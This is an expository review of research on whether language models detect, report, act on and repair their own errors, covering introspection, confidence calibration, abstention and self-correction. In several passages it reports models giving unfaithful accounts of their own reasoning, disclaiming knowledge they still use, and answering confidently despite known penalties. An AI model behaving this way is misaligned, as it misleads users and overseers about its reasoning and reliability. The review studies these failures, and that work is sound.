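The signal that takes the least computation comes from token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two models that read images as well as text, measures internal confidence as a plain average of these probabilities, without logarithms. An average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. A sentence with 29 tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.2 still averages 0.96. Token probabilities also miss widespread misconceptions, because the model may assign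 a high probability to every word of them.

Repeated sampling avoids the first of these problems, because a doubtful year will tend to change from one answer to the next. To deal with differences in wording, researchers often use semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, with seven answers for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different.

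Like a simple count of agreement, semantic entropy misses any error that the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 100 trivia questions by comparing each answer with three further samples from the same model. One of the two models made nine errors, and all three samples agreed with the wrong answer on four of them. The other made eight errors, with full agreement on two.

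Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, while a confidence stated with the answer reached 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are rough because there were so few errors. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties and probably disadvantages the method.

To train a probe, researchers give a model many questions, record the activations (the numbers a layer passes on) from one layer, and label each case by whether the model's answer was right. Because the labels come from outside the model, a probe can in principle catch an error that the model always makes, if the activations behind it differ from those behind correct answers. They may not differ if the model learned a misconception from its training text in the same way as it learned true facts. A probe may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of question, as P(IK) did on story completion.

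*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to recover a well-calibrated confidence from the activations of a model that forecasts events, although the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. The probes could do this from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The paper describes the overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". That may be too generous, because the probes learned which activations mattered by training on known outcomes, and the model itself may have no way to read its activations like this.

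### A circuit that recognises familiar names

Some internal signals affect a model's answers even when no probe is used. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions research that identified circuits for distinguishing known entities from unknown ones. In 2025, Anthropic described one such circuit in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

In this circuit, a question to the assistant activates a group of internal features that by default lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that". Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers because the name is familiar. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model replies that it does not know, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model invented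 an answer about Batkin.

The circuit can misfire without interference when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model knows almost nothing about the person. This is a plausible explanation for the invented thesis title, if the botanist's name had appeared a few times in the training data. The circuit shows that a model can have some signal about the limits of its knowledge, but that signal is whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer will be right.

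### Can a model report something that outsiders cannot see?

A model's account of its own processing can be false even when its answer is right. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had worked out the answer, the model described steps it had not used. On another calculation, its description did match its processing.

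A model can describe its own state correctly without introspecting. For example, temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and a model might correctly report that its temperature was high. But as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models that wrote a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the text. Aoki and colleagues therefore require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that the model can get the information from its internal state, while an outsider who sees only its input and output cannot reliably recover it.

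In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and tested whether they did so better than other models could. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply to a question would be, without letting it write the reply. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on the same facts about them. One possible explanation is that a model simulates its reply internally and reads off the character.

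This ability was narrow and failed for properties that depended on longer replies, which would be hard to simulate in a single pass through the network. Models had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them, and the training did not clearly improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also question the comparison. A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training data and in many other ways. A fairer comparison needs a second model that is almost identical to the first.

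Song and colleagues ran this comparison on 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured each model's preference directly:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and computed ΔMeta, the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

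Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. A model's replies also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The same was true when the task was to choose the next word. So the models answered questions about language without drawing on the probabilities they use to produce it. This is strong evidence against one kind of introspection, but it doesn't show whether the same models can report doubts about facts.

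### Neurofeedback experiments

In human neurofeedback, people watch a score that depends on their brain activity and learn to change the score. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They recorded a model's activations as it processed sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, and measured how far these activations pointed in a chosen direction. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 based on the result. The model then saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to label a new one.

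The model's accuracy improved with more examples. It did best on a direction in its activations that separated moral from immoral sentences, but it also did fairly well on some directions with no obvious meaning, especially those along which its activations varied most. It still performed well below an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues infer that a model can report only a small part of its internal activity.

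In another test, models had to write a sentence that would produce a given label, and their activations moved in the right direction. Aoki and colleagues object that this requires no introspection. A model that has seen examples about helping people can write another sentence about helping people, and the new words will change its activations. A similar objection applies to the labelling task, because the model could learn from the text alone which kinds of sentence receive which label.

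Aoki and colleagues removed this possibility by keeping the words the same. Each of their four models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 from a probe on its activations, and it was instructed to maximize this score. In one version, the probe measured how positive the model's internal representation of the sentence was. The model was not told what the probe measured, so it had to find out by changing its activations and observing the score.

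The models did not reliably control their internal states. Their representations became more positive when the score rewarded this, but also when it rewarded the opposite and when it was random. Some comparisons were statistically significant, but the effects were small and differed between models and datasets. This weakens the earlier evidence that models can control their internal states. It has less bearing on whether they can report them, which is easier.

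Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labelled examples to test whether models could report which of their internal beliefs was dominant. They then altered the internal state directly. A model that relied on patterns in the visible text should have kept giving the same label, but the labels changed with the internal state. Yalon and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of monitoring.

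### Concept injection

Lindsey, at Anthropic, used a similar intervention to test whether models notice changes in their own processing. He obtained an activation pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern while it was responding, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

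With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the result.

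However, the model failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The model may also have invented the vivid descriptions that often accompanied its successful reports.

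Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to noticing a mistake. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as its own. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with an earlier internal state, and not just judged whether it suited the conversation.

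Some of these results may have simpler explanations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses a proposal by Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated concept injection in openly available models. An injection changes which words a model predicts, so the model may process the prompt as unusual and could then report an anomaly without representing its own state as such. The same paper cites Rivera and Africa, who found that a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent and identification of new concepts to 71.2 per cent, without false alarms. So the low success rate without this training may be partly due to models not having learned to report such changes.

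Other models show less of this ability, or show it in a way that is easy to miss. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight openly available models by altering their computation in some trials and only pretending to in others, then asking whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no" in all 94 trials with a real change and all 96 without one. Its answers were useless for detecting changes, but its confidence in them separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.647, which implies that it tended to be less confident when something had changed. One other model showed a weaker effect, and six showed none. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave a usable answer in only about one trial in seven.

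A perfect score on concept injection would show that a model can report its internal states, at least the kinds that researchers inject, but not that it can report its doubts.

### The part of a model's activity that it can put into words

Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic have since investigated which internal states have access to this route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with a small change to a model's activations at some layer. The change will make some words more likely and others less likely, now or later in the text. They measured these effects across a thousand texts and averaged them:

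J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position in the text. Applying J to an activation gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. An activation's J-space component is the part that consists of a few patterns corresponding to such words.

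In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When the researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

The researchers then split the full representation of each concept into a J-space component, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical representation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in only 5 per cent, and this effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. Likewise, the model reported injected thoughts mainly when they were in the J-space.

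A state outside the J-space can still affect what a model does. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens unless the model first read a question about when the events took place. Likewise, a doubt could influence an answer without the model being able to report it, and a direct question about confidence might sometimes make it reportable. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this for doubts in general. But in one of their examples, the lens shows a model registering a bug in code it was asked to read, so at least some signals of error reach the J-space.

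The lens is an approximation. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, but many doubts would take several words to express. The main results also come from one company's study of its own models.

### Does stated uncertainty match internal uncertainty?

A model can report its uncertainty faithfully and still be badly calibrated. A report is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whereas calibration depends on how often the answers are right. If a model's internal confidence is 60 per cent and it reports 60 per cent, the report is faithful even if only 40 per cent of such answers are right.

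According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Yona and colleagues found that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, whether in numbers or in phrases such as "it is likely that". Liu and Cohan found the same. Special prompts and existing calibration methods did not solve the problem, although telling models in a prompt that they have good metacognition consistently helped.

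*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for 30 models. On individual questions, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their internal confidence, as measured by token probabilities. The relationship was closer on easier questions and for stronger base models. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence, and the gap between their stated and internal confidence was larger.

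One reason for the mismatch may be that stated confidence mainly measures how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The pattern held for four ordinary models and four reasoning models. Token probabilities, once calibrated, were more closely related to correctness. So a stated confidence of "90 per cent" may accurately reflect the model's commitment, but a user could easily mistake it for the probability that the answer is right.

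Stated confidence can still be useful. It was the best signal in the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, though it was somewhat unstable even there. When they used equivalent wording to ask again about the same answers, the ratings changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Models may also be getting better at reporting some of what determines their answers. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not.

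The first claim, as Golilarz and colleagues state it, is false, because token probabilities, repeated samples and activations all help to predict errors. The weaker version, that models have such signals but cannot report them, is too strong as a general rule but often true of a particular answer. The first claim may also hold for some errors. If a model has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact and repeats it every time, there may be no internal signal that the answer is wrong.

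## Whether models act on their doubts

The second claim is that any signal of error a model has does not affect what it does. To test this, researchers need to give a model options besides answering, such as abstaining, taking an answer back or asking for a hint, and check whether it uses them more often when it is likely to be wrong.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the problem on how researchers grade models. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

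A typical benchmark, like many school exams, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, its expected score is 72, with an expected 28 errors. If it answers "I don't know" to them instead, it makes no errors but scores only 60.

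Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the question itself should announce. The prompt names a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, as in the bet described earlier. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 30 per cent chance loses 1.8. On the imaginary test, the guesser's score falls from 72 to −12, and the model that abstains keeps its 60.

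Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a reply rated fair despite factual errors.

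Kalai and colleagues also explain why a base model produces false statements. They consider a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, in which a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They prove that a base model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus two corrections. One is the ratio of valid to false responses, which is small for a question such as someone's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The other is how poorly calibrated the model is at the cut-off, which prediction training tends to keep small. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to have seen each one. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

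This does not make false answers inevitable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Their argument about grading shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but they did not train models under different grading rules and compare the results, so it does not establish that current models guess for this reason.

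### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

A model that guesses only because tests usually reward guessing might stop if the prompt announced a penalty for wrong answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with models such as Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 99 per cent sure.

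The models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence on that exam was 51 per cent. At penalties of 10 or more, it should have answered only when it was at least 91 per cent sure, but its decisions matched this rule on only 19 per cent of questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer hardly changed their behaviour.

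Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to answer, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold implied by the penalty. This raised every model's score, which they interpret as evidence that the models have useful confidence but fail to use it. However, much of the improvement probably came from answering fewer questions, regardless of which ones were skipped. At high penalties, all ten models still scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam, while a model that never answered would have scored zero. Their stated confidence was also badly inflated, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

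A model could fail to abstain for several reasons, and Moon (2026) tried to separate them in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used 12 versions of four openly available models with three to eight billion parameters. Moon's prompts gave t points for abstaining, one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, so answering is again worthwhile only when p is above t.

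At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line to the prompt that told them to reply only with their answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the words "I abstain" and almost ignoring the threshold. Without the line, they sometimes contradicted themselves, for example by abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. In the worst case, a model's decisions were contradictory on 40 per cent of questions.

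Another of Moon's tests removed the need for self-assessment. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and gave the scoring rule, so the model only had to compare two numbers. The average was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This was a failure of control that better monitoring could not have fixed, because the prompt already contained the information that monitoring would provide.

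Larger models do respond to thresholds. According to Moon, a 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues includes a test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. It is unclear why these models adjusted when those of Wang and colleagues barely did. A threshold may be easier to apply than a penalty, because a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. Models can also abstain too much. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 0.1.

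### Taking an answer back

A model that ignores penalties might still abstain on the right questions. Kumaran had models answer factual questions, then allowed them to abstain in a second phase.

| Model | Abstained where the first answer was right | Abstained where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 7% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 17% |

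All four models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong, but the practical benefit varied greatly. If the answers otherwise stayed the same, abstaining would raise GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered from 64 to 80 per cent, but it would answer only 28 per cent of all questions. Gemma 4's accuracy would rise only from 57.8 to 58.6 per cent.

A correlation between errors and abstention doesn't prove that a model abstains because its confidence is low, since it might have learned to decline certain kinds of question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this by changing a model's activations to alter its confidence. Its abstentions changed too. The change in confidence accounted for 67 per cent of the total effect, and a shift in the model's policy for when to abstain accounted for another 26 per cent. This is strong evidence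 that internal signals can affect what a model does.

In April 2026, a much broader comparison appeared. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 items to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The items cover six areas: learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention, executive function and help-seeking. In the first five, the model answers a question and then faces two more choices. It can keep its answer or withdraw it, and it can bet that the answer is right or decline the bet. The main measure is

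withdraw delta = P(withdraw, if wrong) − P(withdraw, if right)

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a withdraw delta of 40 percentage points. The delta is zero when a model withdraws right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Cacioli describes three profiles. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini series, showed blanket confidence, keeping nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, taking back 91 to 99 per cent of its answers, even though every answer it gave in four of the five areas was right. Eight models were selective, with an average delta of at least 15 points. The other six did not fit any profile overall.

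According to Cacioli, blanket confidence is consistent with monitoring without control, in which a model detects its likely errors but doesn't act on them. But a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong would behave the same way. Distinguishing the two would require a separate measure of confidence on the same items, such as token probabilities, which Cacioli plans to collect in a later study.

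The paper also compares the models' ranks for accuracy and for average withdraw delta, leaving out DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Rank for accuracy | Rank for withdraw delta | Average withdraw delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
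| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

Accuracy and withdraw delta seem roughly unrelated, with an overall correlation of 0.16. Cacioli calls the two rankings "largely inverted", and several rows fit that description, but GPT-5.4 nano is near the bottom of both. The paper cites a similar inversion in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as independent support, but a later correction to that study's scoring removed most of that inversion. Someone choosing a model can still infer little from a high accuracy score about whether the model will withdraw its mistakes.

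In the help-seeking part, models could answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline for a quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 71 of 72 items, although both were good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for a hint on about 14 per cent. Cacioli concludes that judging an answer after giving it and seeking help beforehand may be separate abilities.

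The scoring makes this less certain. Since an answer given after a hint earns at most half a point, a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet averaged 0.91 out of 1 in this part, so it must have been right on about nine items in ten. Answering directly was usually the best choice, and Haiku, which asked for more hints, scored only 0.80. Sonnet may have missed a few chances to use a hint, but the test would be more informative if using a hint lowered the maximum score by less.

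The study also has a single author. It tested each model on each item only once, so nobody knows how stable the results are. Moving the cut-offs for the profiles by five percentage points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Results varied greatly between areas, with Sonnet's delta ranging from 8 points in learning to 93 in executive function. Some models may also answer "keep" more readily than others at the same level of confidence.

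### Leaving a diagnosis to a radiologist

RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam"), a July 2026 test of medical image reading from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, used newer models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could say "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number of points, and "I don't know" scored zero.

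The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points on the main measure, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. This measure combines accuracy with confidence, so the gap alone does not show that models are worse at judging their answers. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but Fable 5 beat it on the main measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best model on a third measure, which includes how well a model refers uncertain cases to a specialist.

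According to the lab, several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. The problem was worst among openly available models and those with special medical training. These models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should abstain from answering some questions no matter how much it knows. For example, a dog owner might say that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, as this one does, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so that a model cannot succeed by refusing everything.

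Abstention among the 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical dataset, and a model's size made little difference. Most surprisingly, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained on unanswerable questions 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary assistants from which developers had made them.

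This happened even in mathematics and science, the areas that such training emphasises. The researchers created some of the tests by deleting everything but the final question from ordinary problems, leaving questions such as "How much did she earn in total?" The reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave an answer based on it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

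The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. This doubt was part of the text from which the model produced its answer, so the failure was clearly one of control. But written doubt is not always a useful signal, because models such as s1.1, which learned to write "Wait" and criticise themselves, also expressed doubts about questions that had answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say so in their answers.

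Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to classify replies as abstentions or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and only two pairs isolate the effect of reasoning training. The result is therefore a warning about one way of training models to reason, and newer reasoning models may do better.

### Disclaiming knowledge

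A model can also say that it doesn't know something when it does. This matters to financial analysts who test a model's forecasts on past events, because the test is only fair if the model hasn't already learned what happened. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, examined whether models can tell what they have already learned. They used 2,226 facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates, interest-rate decisions and share prices.

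Qian and colleagues first asked the model to pick the right value from three or four options. In a separate prompt, they asked it to pick a value again, along with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value" and a guess. To measure knowledge, they used only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also adjusted the scoring of interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not help. Guessing at random would be right about 27 per cent of the time.

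GPT-5 was right on 76 per cent of the 1,340 facts but claimed to know only 38 per cent of them. It was right on 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 per cent of those it said it did not know. Its claims therefore helped predict whether it was right, but a system that abstained whenever it said it did not know a fact would withhold many right answers. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right on 59 per cent and claimed to know 5 per cent.

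These disclaimers may be more accurate than they seem. GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, 55.51. A person might likewise be unable to recall a price to the cent but recognise it in a list. The model may have had some knowledge of the price without being sure of it, and it had only two phrases to choose from.

When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 per cent. The model almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes but continued to use that knowledge. Other models claimed knowledge they lacked. Llama-3.3-70B continued to claim knowledge of events for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. All four large models in the study date from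 2025 or earlier.

### Unable to abstain, or trained not to?

Models that fail to act on their doubts may lack the ability, or training may have taught them to answer regardless. Some evidence points to training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model after successive stages of post-training. Training on examples of good replies and on human preferences mostly made the model better at abstaining, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made it worse. Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was nine percentage points higher after preference training than after the previous stage.

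Getting models to abstain more is also fairly easy. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless refusals. According to The Decoder, Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 because the model declines more often instead of giving a wrong answer. These changes suggest that inability alone doesn't explain why models fail to abstain.

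However, models can abstain more often without abstaining on the right questions. In Moon's experiment, the line that raised abstention to 91 per cent did not make the models follow the threshold any more closely. The evidence on whether models can learn this kind of control is mixed. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better decisions when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This suggests that those models had the separate abilities but did not combine them on their own.

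Moon also trained a model with seven billion parameters to follow stated thresholds, but it did not consistently apply thresholds it had not been trained on. After training on four thresholds instead of two, it answered less often as the threshold rose. It still failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions did not match the rule closely enough. The result shows that a little training may not be enough, though a test of one small model cannot establish that such control is impossible. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accordingly treats it as an open question whether developers should train a model to abstain or leave it unchanged and use a separate selector to filter its answers.

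A third possibility, which fits Moon's small models best, is that nobody trained them to weigh the probability of a mistake against the penalty for it. Ordinary grading doesn't reward this skill, because always answering gets the best score. Such a model might have a useful signal of error, and even abstain more often on questions it would get wrong, but still respond badly when the penalty changes.

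The second claim is therefore false as a general rule, since confidence does affect abstention, but it describes many models' response to stated risks quite well. Better incentives could improve that response, but they could not make a model withdraw an error that it has no reason to doubt. On six trick questions in Cacioli's battery, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, kept all of them, and bet that each was right.

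## Whether models can find and repair their own mistakes

A model that withdraws a wrong answer avoids misleading the user but doesn't give them the right one. The third claim is that models can't find and repair their own mistakes without outside help, which is called intrinsic self-correction.

Suppose a model has to add up the price of three notebooks at £4 each and two pens at £1.50 each. It writes that the notebooks cost £12, the pens £3.50 and the total £15.50. To repair this, it must first notice that something is wrong. It must then locate the mistake in the price of the pens rather than in the addition. Finally, it must correct the pens to £3 and the total to £15, while leaving the notebooks at £12.

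*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues showing that a model may be unable to find a mistake alone but able to correct it once someone has located it. Whether a model notices a mistake also depends on how plausible the mistake is. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted 31 per cent of wrong answers that were hard to tell from the right one, 11 per cent of those that were easier to tell apart and 2 per cent of those unrelated to the question. A model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

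Models can sometimes repair errors they don't detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on 500 mathematical problems each. One, a Claude model, detected only 10 per cent of its errors but repaired 61 per cent over several rounds of reflection. It may simply have solved the problems again and reached different answers. All three models did worse when given hints about the location of the error, but a model wrote the hints, so some may have pointed to the wrong step.

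### The arithmetic of self-review

A review can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the accuracy before the review, c the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

and the review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than as.

On average, a critic with c = 0.3 and s = 0.05 repairs 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. If the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the critic repairs 12 answers and spoils 3, so accuracy rises to 69 per cent. If the model gets 90 right, the same critic repairs 3 answers and spoils 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5 per cent, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

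| Accuracy before review | Highest spoil rate at which review breaks even, if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

A more accurate model therefore needs a better critic to gain anything. In two of Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each corrected 35 per cent of their wrong answers. The smaller model turned 19.1 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones, compared with only 5.4 per cent for the larger model. The smaller model still gained 25.5 percentage points because it started at 17.4 per cent accuracy, while the larger one started at 89.3 per cent and lost 1.1 points.

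More rounds of review do not avoid this problem. If c and s stay the same, accuracy moves towards c/(c + s), whatever it was at the start. For the critic above, this limit is 85.7 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent goes to 69, 75 and 79 per cent, and one that starts at 90 falls to 88.5, 87.5 and 86.9. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for each question separately:

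accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − c − s)^t × (L − a), where L = c/(c + s)

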